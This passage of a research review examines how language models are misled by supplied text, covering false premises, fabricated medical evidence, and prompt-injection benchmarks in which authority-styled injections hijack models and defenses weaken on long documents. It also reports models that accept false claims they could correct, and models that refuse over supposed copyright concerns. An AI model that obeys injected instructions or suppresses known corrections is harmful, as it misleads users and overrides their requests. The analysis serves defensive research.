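In *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for attention heads that make a model accept a false premise in a question. They collected facts that Llama 2 could state when asked directly, such as Einstein's 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics, and wrote questions that assumed something false, such as that he won the 1920 prize. On questions about films, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 100% when asked directly to 24.3% when the question contained a false premise.

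Yuan and colleagues located the heads with a form of activation patching. They ran each question twice, once as written and once with a placeholder such as "XX" in place of the false detail. They then reran the original, replacing one head's output with its output from the placeholder run and holding all the other heads at their original values. If this raised the probability of the true fact in a fill-in-the-blank test, that head had been interfering with recall. A few heads had a much larger effect than the rest. Most of these were in the first half of the network, and the two whose behavior the paper illustrates attended mainly to nearby words, without connecting the false detail to the subject of the question.

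Silencing five of these heads at the tokens of the false detail raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the film questions from 46.5% to 77.7%. Silencing randomly chosen heads left it at 46.2%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, silencing 15 heads raised accuracy from 24.3% to 59.0%. Silencing heads found with questions about prizes also raised accuracy on the film questions. This was reliable in the smaller model but less so in the larger one, where accuracy ranged from 38% to 63% depending on which prize questions were used to find the heads.

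The random control makes it likely that these heads carry the influence of the false detail. It is less clear whether silencing them makes the model detect the error. Silencing them hides part of what the model would have read about "1920", so it may fill in the year it learned in training. Yuan and colleagues counted a reply as correct if it contained the true fact, which doesn't distinguish detecting the error from filling in the year.

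The later work on Llama 3.1 and Gemma didn't retest these heads, but its findings make it risky to assume that other models have a small, fixed set of false premise heads. Heads in Gemma changed roles with the form of the text, and Llama 3.1 8B had few specialised heads.

### What makes the context more persuasive

Models are more likely to accept a false claim when it is part of a coherent passage. Li and colleagues report that models given a coherent false paragraph almost inevitably give the paragraph's answer.

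The apparent source also matters. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added one invented sentence supporting a wrong option to multiple-choice medical questions. Across 11 configurations of models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and the models abandoned 51.5% of the answers they had originally got right.

They abandoned 65.2% of those answers when the sentence was a plain statement, and only slightly more (69.5%) when it claimed to come from an authority such as a clinical guideline. They abandoned far fewer (18.5%) when it was presented as a patient's belief. Invented exceptions to a rule were much more effective (64.1%) than irrelevant but striking details (20.9%).

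Some of these changed answers may have been reasonable, because clinicians who reviewed a sample of the questions judged that the original answer was still correct after the added sentence in only 84.3% of cases.

In a second test, the models saw a supporting sentence for every option, including a true one for the correct option. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added sentences. The invented scores suggest a simpler explanation than good judgment. If the sentences raise every option's score equally, the differences between options stay the same, and the answer again depends on stored knowledge. This cancellation can't fully explain the results, though, because accuracy on one set of expert questions rose from 48.7% to 56.3%.

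*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) used 8,627 of the same questions to compare fabricated evidence with a bare assertion that a wrong option was correct. The bare assertion misled models more often. GPT-5.4 chose the false option 21% of the time after fabricated evidence and 49% after the assertion. The figures were 43% and 62% for gpt-oss-120b, and 63% and 73% for R1-14B, a smaller reasoning model. An assertion from a patient raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the false option by only 4 percentage points, compared with 71 for one from an authority.

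This is consistent with the finding about coherence, since the coherent paragraphs also stated the false answer outright. With fabricated evidence, the model has to work out which option the evidence supports, and it can check each step against its medical knowledge. An assertion names the option directly and, in a multiple-choice test, may also resemble an answer key.

Linzmayer and Elhadad found some support for this difference in 40 pieces of reasoning by R1-14B that led to the false answer without mentioning the added false sentence. They cut each one off at various points, attached the first part to the same question without that sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. The false answer typically reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through the reasoning when the sentence gave fabricated evidence, and almost three quarters of the way through when it made an assertion.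 Evidence seems to redirect the reasoning, while an assertion has more of its effect near the end. But the sample was small, and models may commit to any answer late if nothing redirects them earlier.

### Whether larger models are harder to mislead

Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024), in *Too Big to Fool*, tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four open families on multiple-choice questions, with a hint that named a wrong option as correct. They measured the share of its original accuracy that each model lost:

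relative accuracy drop = (original accuracy − accuracy with the hint) / original accuracy

In every family, the larger model lost a smaller share of its accuracy on average. The larger models weren't simply ignoring hints, because all the models scored close to 100% when the hint was correct. Larger models were also generally better at following an instruction to choose a wrong answer, except in the Gemma family. A further test, which showed the models only the answer options, suggested that memorised test questions were not the main explanation.

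Samsami and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at checking a hint against what they learned in training. But larger models may just have learned more to check it against. Suppose two models always answer correctly when they have learned the answer, guess among four options when they haven't, and follow hints only when guessing. A model with 40% accuracy has learned 20% of the answers and guesses another 20% correctly, so false hints reduce its accuracy to 20%, a relative drop of half. A model with 85% accuracy has learned 80% and guesses 5% correctly, so false hints reduce its accuracy to 80%, a relative drop of about 6%. The relative drops differ greatly even though both models follow the same rule for when to accept a hint.

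Results for newer models are mixed. The order of the three models in Linzmayer and Elhadad's study fits the idea that more capable models resist better, but the models differ in much more than size. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy without misleading text, at 83.5%, but abandoned 65.0% of its correct answers when given such text. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with minimal reasoning, abandoned 37.5%.

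More reasoning didn't consistently help either. It lowered the rate from 39.6% to 36.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 42.6% to 39.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but raised it from 37.5% to 54.0% for Flash-Lite. A model that reasons longer may find more objections to a false claim, or more ways to justify it.

### Medical trials of toasters and mustard gas

What a model learned in training should be most useful when a claim is absurd. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* with MedCounterFact, a dataset built from 203 questions about real clinical trials. They replaced the treatment in each question, and throughout the trial reports, with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. They left the results unchanged, so a model might read a trial of a ladder, a SIM card or mustard gas that reported the original treatment's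 results. The model then had to say whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or uncertain.

Without the trial reports, the nine models often answered "uncertain" when a strange treatment had been substituted for the original. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer that had been correct for the original treatment. Telling them to be sceptical helped only a little. Even with that instruction, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers was more than 13 percentage points higher, on average, for the substituted treatments than for the originals. Neither model size nor additional medical training made a clear difference. The models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B, all older than the strongest current models.

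Sometimes a model's reasoning mentioned something odd but explained it away. One model suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. With toxic substances, up to 80% of replies showed no sign that the model had detected a problem.

Answering "higher" isn't necessarily a mistake if the question asks what the studies found. The model may be reasoning from what it was given, as with a premise that supplies a usable number. But a careful reader would also point out that a trial of mustard gas as a treatment can't be genuine, or that the report must contain an error. The models rarely pointed this out, even when they could answer in their own words.

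Mo and colleagues also trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's internal activations to distinguish everyday objects from real treatments, then applied it to each mention of "toaster" in the altered trial reports. After about six mentions, the probe consistently classified "toaster" as a treatment. It didn't do so when the word appeared in random sentences from medical trials, so medical vocabulary alone doesn't explain the change.

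Mo and colleagues describe this as the context overwriting the model's knowledge of toasters. The probe may instead have detected that "toaster" was the name of the thing on trial in those reports. Someone reading a story about a talking teapot also treats the teapot as a character without forgetting what teapots are. The result concerns one word in one small model and a single input, not a gradual change of belief over a long session.

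### Why developers want models to trust supplied text

A model's stored knowledge stops at the end of its training and is unreliable on obscure subjects. Developers therefore often connect models to a search system that finds relevant documents and puts them in the context, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation. This lets a model answer questions about yesterday's news or a company's current refund policy. When a document disagrees with the model's memory, the memory may be out of date, so the approach works only if the model uses the document.

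Researchers count following the context over memory as an error in some tests and as correct in others. Li and colleagues used six datasets in which the remembered answer was correct and the context was misleading, and five in which the model was supposed to follow the context. One of the five was NQ-Swap, in which other researchers had replaced the answer in each passage with a different one. A model scored a point for repeating the replacement.

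Training for this purpose can't be the original cause of copying, because GPT-2 small copied without it. But later training can strengthen the tendency. Mo and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained to reason about medicine and found that the training improved the model's use of evidence but also made it rely more on the context.

### Whether training can separate corrections from falsehoods

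A model that learns from documents that are always right has no reason to learn anything beyond copying them. To learn when not to copy, it also needs examples of false documents, and some clue that distinguishes them. Probability theory shows what the clues could be. If a document makes a claim,

odds that the claim is true = prior odds × (chance of the document making the claim if it is true / chance if it is false)

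How strongly a model should believe a claim it reads depends on how likely the claim seemed from its stored knowledge and how reliable the source is. Suppose a source is 99 times as likely to make a claim if it is true as if it is false. If the model initially sees a 1% chance that a company has appointed a new chief executive, reading this from the source should raise its estimate to 50%. If it sees a one-in-a-million chance that a toaster works against HIV, the same source should raise its estimate only to about one in 10,000.

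Training could therefore teach a model to accept changes to facts that often change, such as who runs a company, and to resist changes to facts that don't. It could also teach the model which sources to discount. The weak effect of patients' claims suggests that models already discount some sources. But in those experiments, only a few words in the prompt indicated a source's authority, and anyone can write those words.

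However it is trained, a model can't tell a true report from an equally plausible false one if both seem to come from the same source and it knows nothing else about the matter. Adjusting attention heads doesn't solve this, because it makes the model rely more on one source of information without identifying which is right. Making the model copy less from the text in front of it would lead it to reject useful corrections along with falsehoods.

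Warnings have a limited effect too. When Zhou and colleagues told three models that the added medical information might be false, the share of correct answers the models abandoned fell by 10 to 14 percentage points. Mo and colleagues had a separate model flag implausible evidence, but the two small models they tested still tended to accept it.

Looking for independent evidence can help more. On a set of especially difficult questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned 81.5% of its correct answers after reading a false claim, but only 16.1% when it could search the web and check sources. Flash-Lite still abandoned 40.7% with the same tools. Search also adds more text that the model has to evaluate.

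## What long and irrelevant text adds

When an assistant searches the web or works through a long email thread, its context can fill with tens of thousands of words, most of them unrelated to the current question. Adding text changes several things at once, and these changes need not all have the same effect, though people often say that a long context makes a model easier to mislead.

Suppose Dana's message is one of 200 in a thread. The context can then vary in its total length, in the position of the line about tulips, in the distance between that line and the user's request, which should govern the reply, and in whether the other emails are relevant (about the meeting) or irrelevant (about parking). Moving the line about tulips from the top of the thread to the bottom changes its position and distance but not the length. Replacing the parking emails with equally long ones about the meeting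 changes only the relevance. Pasting more emails between the request and Dana's message changes the length, position and distance together, which is what happens in most real conversations and many experiments.

### How extra tokens dilute attention

In the attention formula, the weights on all the tokens add up to one, so every new token takes a share from the others. Suppose one token scores 8 points above each of n competitors, which all have the same score. Its weight is

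e⁸ / (e⁸ + n)

Since e⁸ is about 2,981, the token gets about 75% of the attention when n is 1,000, 23% when n is 10,000 and 3% when n is 100,000. Its share falls because the attention is split among more tokens, even though the token matches the query equally well each time.

This is an idealisation, because real competitors don't all score the same. A head can learn to score most of them so low that even 100,000 hardly matter. The useful token can also score higher, and it needs only another 2.3 points (the natural logarithm of 10) to keep its share against ten times as many competitors.

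Trained models compensate, at least partly. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models up to about 512,000 tokens of facts about invented star systems, guilds and creatures, then asked for individual facts. Every model answered at least 98% of these questions correctly up to about 64,000 tokens. Beyond that, accuracy fell by very different amounts. With 128,000 tokens of plain text, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 38% correctly, compared with 82 to 87% when the same facts were presented as a table, as prose or under headings.

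Dilution also weakens an injected instruction. If the user's request scores u and the injected instruction scores v in the same head, extra text shrinks both attention weights by the same factor and leaves their ratio at e^(u − v). Dilution therefore can't by itself explain why a model would obey an injected instruction more often in a long document. To have that effect, it would have to weaken something that protects the user, such as a warning in the system message, more than it weakens the injection.

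An injected instruction can attract a lot of attention even in a long document. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases a defense on this. The method prompts a model to follow any instruction it finds in a document, identifies the tokens that get the most attention as the model produces its first token, and deletes them before another model does the user's task. This brought attack success rates close to zero, which suggests that length did not keep the model from attending to the injected instructions, although the model had been told to look for them.

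### Injected instructions in short and long versions of the same text

In *MINE* (November 2026), Phan, Pham and Nguyen introduced LC-Inj-SQuAD, which tests the effect of length by comparing short and long versions of the same passages. They started with 694 questions, each with a short passage that contained the answer and an injected instruction. To make the long versions, they kept the sentence with the answer and had a language model write 1,500 to 2,000 words on the same topic to go before it and a similar amount to go after it. The long versions average 4,032 words. The table gives attack success rates without any defense, averaged over five styles of attack.

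| Model | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.2% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76.5% | 73.5% |

Longer text did not consistently make attacks on undefended models more successful. Llama 3.1 70B became easier to hijack, another model became slightly harder, and a third barely changed. The average success rate across the three rose by less than a percentage point. Two of the five attack styles accounted for most of the increase for Llama 3.1 70B. A sixth attack, which planted text at both ends of the passage, also succeeded more often against that model in long passages (98.9%, up from 90.2%).

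The longer text affected the model's answers to the user's question more than its obedience to the injected instruction. A model can obey an injected instruction and still answer the user, and under the simplest attack Llama 3.2 3B often did both. It obeyed about 79% of the time with both the shorter and the longer text, but its rate of correct answers fell from 44.8% to 19.2% with the longer one. The user's question may have had less influence on the output, or the answer may have been harder to find among 4,000 words.

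Length had a larger effect on some defenses. One defense put a reminder before the passage not to follow instructions in it. With this reminder, attacks on Llama 3.1 70B succeeded 43.1% of the time in short passages and 81.4% in long ones. Another defense repeated the user's question after the passage, and the average attack success rate then fell slightly with length in all three models. Distance could explain the difference, because extra text moves the reminder further from the reply but doesn't move the repeated question. However, the reminder became noticeably less effective with length only in Llama 3.1 70B. It did little good in the other two models at either length.

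### LongPIBench

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, August 2026) tests longer and more realistic documents. A model has to review a research paper, screen a job applicant's CV, review a code change or summarise an email thread, and the document contains an instruction that serves the attacker, such as one asking for a high score. The most effective handwritten attack was worded as if it came from someone in charge. It succeeded 61% of the time on average against GPT-5.6 and 98% against Qwen3.5-9B. Without an attack, the models produced the outcome the attacker wanted 8% and 10% of the time, respectively.

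These rates don't show that length was responsible. In email threads of the same length, GPT-4.1 followed simpler injections at most 2% of the time and the one that claimed authority 68% of the time. To isolate length, Liu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B only a paper's abstract, then the abstract with two sections, then the full paper, with the same attack each time. They repeated this with several defenses, including PromptLocate, which tries to find and remove injected text, and MetaSecAlign 8B, a version of the Llama model that its developers trained to resist injections.

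| Text supplied | No defense | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper (length comparison) | 98% | 45% | 78% |
| Full paper (main results) | 100% | 56% | 100% |

The last two rows should agree, since both are for reviews of full papers. But the figures in the third row are identical to the benchmark's averages over all four kinds of task, as are those for the other four defenses in the comparison, so that row may not be a separate measurement. By either row's figures, the two defenses did much worse with full papers. The undefended model started at 92%, which left little room for an increase.

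So in both benchmarks, longer text did more to weaken certain defenses than to make an undefended model follow injected instructions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra text may dilute the signal a defense relies on, or that the relative positions of the trusted and injected instructions may matter, but they did not look inside the models to find out. Training on short examples may also teach a model to recognise injections only in short inputs, much as training on a few styles of attack can leave it vulnerable to others.

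Separate programs that scan for injections also had trouble with long documents. Most of the nine that Liu and colleagues tested either flagged nearly every document or missed most of the attacks. Scanning a document in small pieces reduced the misses but increased the false alarms, as we would expect when one flagged piece is enough to flag the whole document. If a scanner wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag about 63% of harmless documents that have 100 pieces.

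### Where the injected instruction stands

Early work on position was about finding facts. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models used information best when it was near the start or end of the context and worst when it was in the middle, which they called "lost in the middle". The effect is much weaker in recent models, at least for simple questions. Eliav placed facts 10%, 50% and 90% of the way through the text, and recall was still nearly perfect at 64,000 tokens. Models still have trouble with long inputs on harder tasks. In *MemoryDocDataSet* (2026), a test that combines old conversations with long documents, raising the context from 4,096 to 60,000 tokens barely improved a model's score (from 0.317 to 0.323, where 1 is perfect). The paper suggests that the model was losing information in the middle, but comparing two lengths can't show that position was the cause.

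Injected instructions in LongPIBench followed a different pattern. Except in CVs, where the attack on Llama 3.1 8B always worked, it succeeded least often at the start of the text and about as often in the middle as at the end. In code reviews, it succeeded 53% of the time from the first line, 85% from the middle and 87% from the last line. For research papers, the rates were 92%, 100% and 100%. For emails, they were 62%, 71% and 70%, though with 100 threads that difference could be chance.

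If the task comes before the document, an injection on the document's last line is both furthest from the user's instruction and closest to the model's reply. Either position could explain why the injection succeeds. Repeating the task after the document would help separate the two explanations, because the injection would then be close to both the reply and a user instruction.

### How quickly text stops looking like a system message

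Distance from the start also affects how a model represents the developer's instructions. Ye and colleagues used their role probes on gpt-oss-20b to measure how much each token resembled text from a system message. They took 200 conversations, removed all the role tags, shuffled the messages and inserted a correctly tagged system message at token 100. The untagged text at the start scored close to 100%, although none of it was system text. The score then fell almost steadily, and the real system message scored only about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it. When the system message came first, its score still dropped quickly from one token to the next.

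The researchers had trained the probes on text in the same positions under every tag, so the probes could not have learned position as a clue. The model itself seems to treat text near the start much like text from the system. This is reasonable because the system message nearly always comes first, and it fits the position shortcut described earlier.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether this predicts behavior, using 160 prompts in which the system message and the user gave conflicting instructions. They compared how strongly each prompt registered as system text and as user text before the model replied. This comparison had a 74% chance of ranking a prompt where the model followed the user's instruction above one where it did not, versus 59% for the number of tokens alone.

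The finding comes from one model and has limited bearing on very long contexts, because most of the decline happens within the first 100 tokens. Lengthening a document from 10,000 tokens to 100,000 can't make the text seem much less system-like than it already does. The decline also applies to an injected instruction deep in a document, so the instruction would have to pass for the user's words rather than the developer's.

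Developers can weaken their own instructions by adding more of them. Eliav gave models between 10 and 160 rules for writing a short essay. Given ten rules, Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed all of them 93.8% of the time. If the rules were equally hard and independent of each other, it would have obeyed all 80 rules about 60% of the time when given 80 (0.938⁸). It never obeyed all 80, and the other four models did so at most 2% of the time. Rules seem to interfere with each other, so a warning about injected instructions may be less effective in a system message with 80 other rules.

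### Text that has nothing to do with the question

In 2023, Shi and colleagues showed that adding an irrelevant sentence to an arithmetic problem could make the models of the time get it wrong. Such a sentence adds both content and length. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) isolated the effect of length by padding the input with blank space. With 7,500 blank tokens between the evidence and the question, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on a general-knowledge exam fell by 21 points from 63%, while its ability to retrieve the evidence fell by less than two points from 97%. Because this padding also separated the evidence from the question, the paper also tested padding placed before both, and concludes that length alone does harm. A model may therefore find the sentence that contradicts a false premise and still reason badly about it.

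A short irrelevant passage can also make models more likely to accept false claims. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, asked five open models to accept or reject nine false claims about wind energy after reading a short passage about an unrelated everyday activity. Acceptance rose by about 4 to 27 percentage points, in all five models and for all nine claims.

The passages might have made the models more likely to answer "accept" whether or not a claim was true. To check, Zheng and colleagues paired each false claim with a true one, and found that acceptance of the false claims rose by 14 points more than acceptance of the true ones. But the models already accepted about 89% of the true claims, which left little room for an increase. A general push towards "accept" that raised acceptance of a doubtful claim from 30% to 44% would raise acceptance of a claim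 at 89% only to about 94%. This limit accounts for some of the gap, though probably not all of it.

Another of their experiments suggests that merely mentioning something can make a model favour it. The models had to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, after reading a review of features that weren't on the list, such as the packaging. Reviewing the wrong product raised the probability of choosing it by 19 percentage points when the review was favourable and by 17 when it was unfavourable. If the models had been treating the review as evidence, an unfavourable one should have lowered the probability. The result looks more like the copying described earlier, in which a word's score rises because it appears in the context.

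Marking a passage's source with role tags gave limited protection against its effect on unrelated judgments. In a related test of whether models choose the more cautious of two actions, Zheng and colleagues moved the passages from a user's message into a tool's output, and four of the five models still shifted in the same direction as before. This differs from obeying an injected instruction, because the passages contained no instruction to refuse.

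Training can make the problem worse. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report for a large language model, found that the model relied too heavily on the documents it received when the only synthetic long texts in its training data were documents with questions about them. This is a risk when search results contain a lot of irrelevant text.

### Correcting a false claim among half a million tokens

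Eliav's experiment also tested whether models correct a false claim at different text lengths. The question gave a wrong value for something in the text, such as the width of a star, and asked whether it was right. The details were invented, so the model could not rely on its training and had to check the document, as it would for the date of Dana's meeting.

The models rarely agreed with the false claim, whatever the length of the text. The highest rate for any combination of model, length and format was 8.3%, and most were 3% or lower. Instead, the models increasingly declined to answer, often saying that they had too little information. The table gives the share of false claims for which they declined.

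| Model | 2,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 70% | 90% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 32% | 22% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen 27B | 1% | 13% | 36% | not tested |
| Qwen 35B | 4% | 9% | 15% | not tested |

Failing to find the facts can't be the whole explanation. At 64,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered nearly all the plain factual questions correctly, but when asked whether a false value was right, it refused to say 70% of the time. Perhaps a wrong number in the question makes it harder to match the question to the right passage, or the model looks for that number, doesn't find it and reports that the information is missing. Either way, the user doesn't get the correction, but the model hasn't accepted the false claim.

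*Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) had already found that, as contexts grew longer, Claude 3 Sonnet increasingly refused to answer over supposed copyright concerns, while DBRX often summarised the documents instead of answering. But not all models become more cautious. In *MemoryDocDataSet*, the model correctly declined 93.8% of unanswerable questions with the shorter context and 84.4% with the longer one.

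Eliav's question openly invites the model to check the claim, unlike the question about the room on 12 May. Nobody appears to have published a test that varies the length of the text when the question takes the false claim for granted. Models might accept the claim more often in such a test, because they could answer without checking it.

### Changes in stated beliefs over a long session

Some of the text in a long session argues for a position. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question before and after a task. After a ten-round debate with another model about a moral dilemma or a safety question, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. After reading long political texts, models changed between 6.7% (gpt-oss-120b) and 27.2% (Grok 4) of their answers to survey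 questions. All these models are now more than a year old.

"Belief" here means what a model says or which action it chooses, not what it represents internally. Some of the changed answers may be ordinary variation between two replies to the same question. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers after reading, but its net shift towards the text's side was only 7.2 points with conservative texts and 1.4 points with progressive ones, because changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

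Longer text didn't always change the models' answers more. In debates and persuasion attempts, the models' stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while their choices of action kept shifting for longer. When models read 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens, the effect of two conservative books generally grew with length. With two progressive books, a model usually changed its answer early or not at all.

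Geng, Chen and colleagues then tested which parts of the reading mattered. Blanking out the sentences most closely related to each survey question did not consistently reduce the shifts, so they attribute the shifts to the text's broader framing. But they also tested those related sentences alone. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases after reading the full text, 77% after reading only the ten most relevant sentences and 90% after reading the top 50. These percentages appear to rest on only about 30 cases each, but they suggest that a few pages can produce most of the effect of a whole book.

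Eliav cites a 2026 study by Prasad that compared the effects of a conversation's length and content in more than 80,000 trials on six models. Length reliably affected how readily models agreed with the user only in the smaller ones. The content of the earlier turns mattered much more, particularly whether the assistant had been agreeing with the user or correcting mistakes.

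## When a model registers a problem and when it commits to an answer

An assistant that answers "Room 4" to the question about 12 May may have missed the clash between the two dates, or it may have registered the clash and still given the room. To tell which, researchers look for the point in the network where a probe can first detect that something is wrong, and the point where changing a hidden state first changes the reply. When the first point comes well before the second, they often say that the model knew about the problem but answered anyway.

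### Where patching reverses obedience

Wen and colleagues told five models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, to act as customer-service agents for an invented company and decline anything unrelated to its products. The user's message contained injections meant to make the models drop that role, and Qwen3-4B complied with 28% of them. The researchers patched the last token of Qwen3-4B's complying runs with the average from resisting runs, as described earlier, one layer at a time, to see how many would turn into refusals.

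The patch reversed 3.6% of these runs at layer 1, 15.5% at layer 16, 90.5% at layer 24, and more than 85% at the higher layers tested. In all five models, the reversal rate peaked between 63% and 91% of the way through the layers. The peak rates in the main experiments ranged from 77% to 92%.

Resisting and complying runs usually come from different prompts, so the patch might carry over something about the prompt itself. To rule this out, Wen and colleagues used prompts that Qwen3-4B sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted across repeated runs. Without a patch, it resisted 57% of the time. Patching in the average from resisting runs at layer 24 raised this to 93%, while the average from complying runs left it at 54% and random noise of the same size lowered it to 15%. On these prompts, disturbing the network was not enough on its own to make it resist.

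The late peak is weaker evidence about timing than it looks. At the final layer, the network picks the first word of its reply from the last token's hidden state alone, so a patch there is bound to have a large effect. Near the bottom, a patch to the last token can fail because higher layers reread the injected tokens. Reversal rates would probably rise with depth for almost any behavior that depends on earlier text. The experiment shows only when the deciding information reaches the last token. Patching only layer 24's attention output reversed 21.4% of the runs, as did patching only its token-by-token processing, so most of the signal had come from lower layers.

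A probe could detect an attack from layer 1, but a probe at that layer works much like a weighted word count. The last token has drawn on the other tokens only once by then, when their hidden states reflected little more than which words they were. Wen and colleagues tested detectors against harmless questions that used attack-like vocabulary, and measured AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking). AUROC was 0.888 at layer 1 and 0.993 at layer 24. When they disguised the attacks by replacing letters with digits, the layer 1 detector caught 13.3% of them and the layer 24 detector caught them all.

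### Where the effect shrinks or disappears

On 90 successful injections from two varied public collections, the patch again worked best at layer 24, where it reversed 11 (12.2%). Random noise reversed one, so the effect is small but unlikely to be chance. On two collections with more uniform wording, the patch reversed 70% and 66%, compared with 13% and 32% for noise.

For indirect injection, Wen and colleagues hid the instruction in a simulated search result on one of 300 topics. Qwen3-4B complied in 150 of 600 cases. The average from resisting runs reversed at most 43.3% of those cases, at the top layer, and random noise reversed just as many. They attribute this to averaging over so many topics that the result loses whatever separates resisting from complying.

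A follow-up used hidden states from the direct injections instead, on a separate set of 60 prompts, 44 of which had succeeded. These reversed 95.5% of the successes at layer 24, compared with 15.9% for the average hidden state from the prompts in that set that the model had resisted. The late layers can evidently still stop the model from obeying an indirect injection. But the follow-up didn't report a comparison with random noise, which had done so well in the main test. The replies after patching were also refusals, whereas an assistant that meets the line about tulips should leave out the poem and still summarise Dana's email. A patch that made the model more likely to refuse in general could reverse nearly every case without affecting whatever made the model treat the line as an instruction.

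The late peak disappeared in agents. In Mistral-7B, a probe perfectly distinguished tool outputs with injections from those without, starting at the first layer, but patching a single token did no better than noise at any layer. A probe for whether the agent would comply reached an AUROC of only 0.72 on one benchmark and 0.54 on another, so the probes detected injections far more reliably than they predicted compliance. With reasoning switched on, the peak reversal rate for Qwen3-4B fell to 21%. In a larger Qwen model that sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, the peak was 6%, compared with 4% for noise. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents and reasoning models commit gradually, over many generated tokens, so no single prompt token would control the outcome.

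### A false claim inside a routine task

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, looked for a similar gap with false premises. They had a language model write 300 requests that each contained a false claim, and checked them by hand. One asked for the key features of Tesla's Model S when it launched in 2008, although the car launched in 2012. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the date when it received the request alone. When the user also said they were writing a literature review and asked for formal LaTeX prose that kept to what they had outlined, the model wrote about the car's debut in 2008.

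Chen and colleagues call this correction suppression. The suppression rate is the share of the premises the model corrected in isolation that it fully accepted within a task.

| Model | Corrected in isolation | Suppression rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 47.4% |
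| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 19.3% |

A premise counted as suppressed if the model accepted it in any of up to ten versions of the task, so these rates are higher than the failure rate on a single request. In a separate test that combined all the parts of the framing, GPT-5.1 fully accepted 30.0% of the premises and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 4.0%. If each try had a 4% chance of failure, ten independent tries would produce at least one failure about 34% of the time, which is close to Claude's suppression rate.

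Much of the framing's effect came from instructions about the form of the reply. Across six models, full acceptance of false premises averaged 1.8% with no framing. Explaining who the user was and why they were asking added only 0.4 percentage points. A length limit added 8.9 points, a mild request to keep to the task added 10.1, and the whole framing added 32.6. Gemini and DeepSeek accepted more false premises with a 3,000-word limit than with a 50-word limit, so a lack of space doesn't explain the limit's effect.

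Stronger instructions had larger effects. Gemini accepted 29.0% of the premises when the user mildly discouraged extra comments, and 84.0% when the user wrote that there was no need to verify the basics. The second user has arguably asked not to be corrected, but would probably still want to know about a wrong date in their thesis. Wrong dates were among the errors that Qwen3.5-9B accepted most often. It accepted 54.2% of them at least once, compared with 28.2% of misattributed achievements.

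### What "the model knows" could mean here

To find out whether the task made the model overlook the error, Chen and colleagues examined 134 premises that Qwen3.5-9B had corrected in isolation and accepted in a task. They measured its surprise at the false claim with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the claim, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token given the text before it. A perplexity of 8 is the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity with and without the task correlated at 0.96, and the hidden states at the claim pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity was above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction). Chen and colleagues conclude that the model registers the error in both cases and fails only when it selects a response.

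The measurements don't support that conclusion. They compare two framings of the same false claim, so a model that didn't know when the Model S launched would produce matching numbers too. A test of whether the model registers the error would compare its surprise at "2008" with its surprise at "2012". The network's design also guarantees part of the match, because later text cannot change an earlier token's hidden states. In the published examples, the format and scope instructions, which suppressed corrections most, come after the claim.

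Qwen3.5-9B has the facts in one sense, because it outputs them when given the request alone. The surprise measurements don't show whether its hidden states mark a claim as false while it is writing the paragraph in LaTeX.

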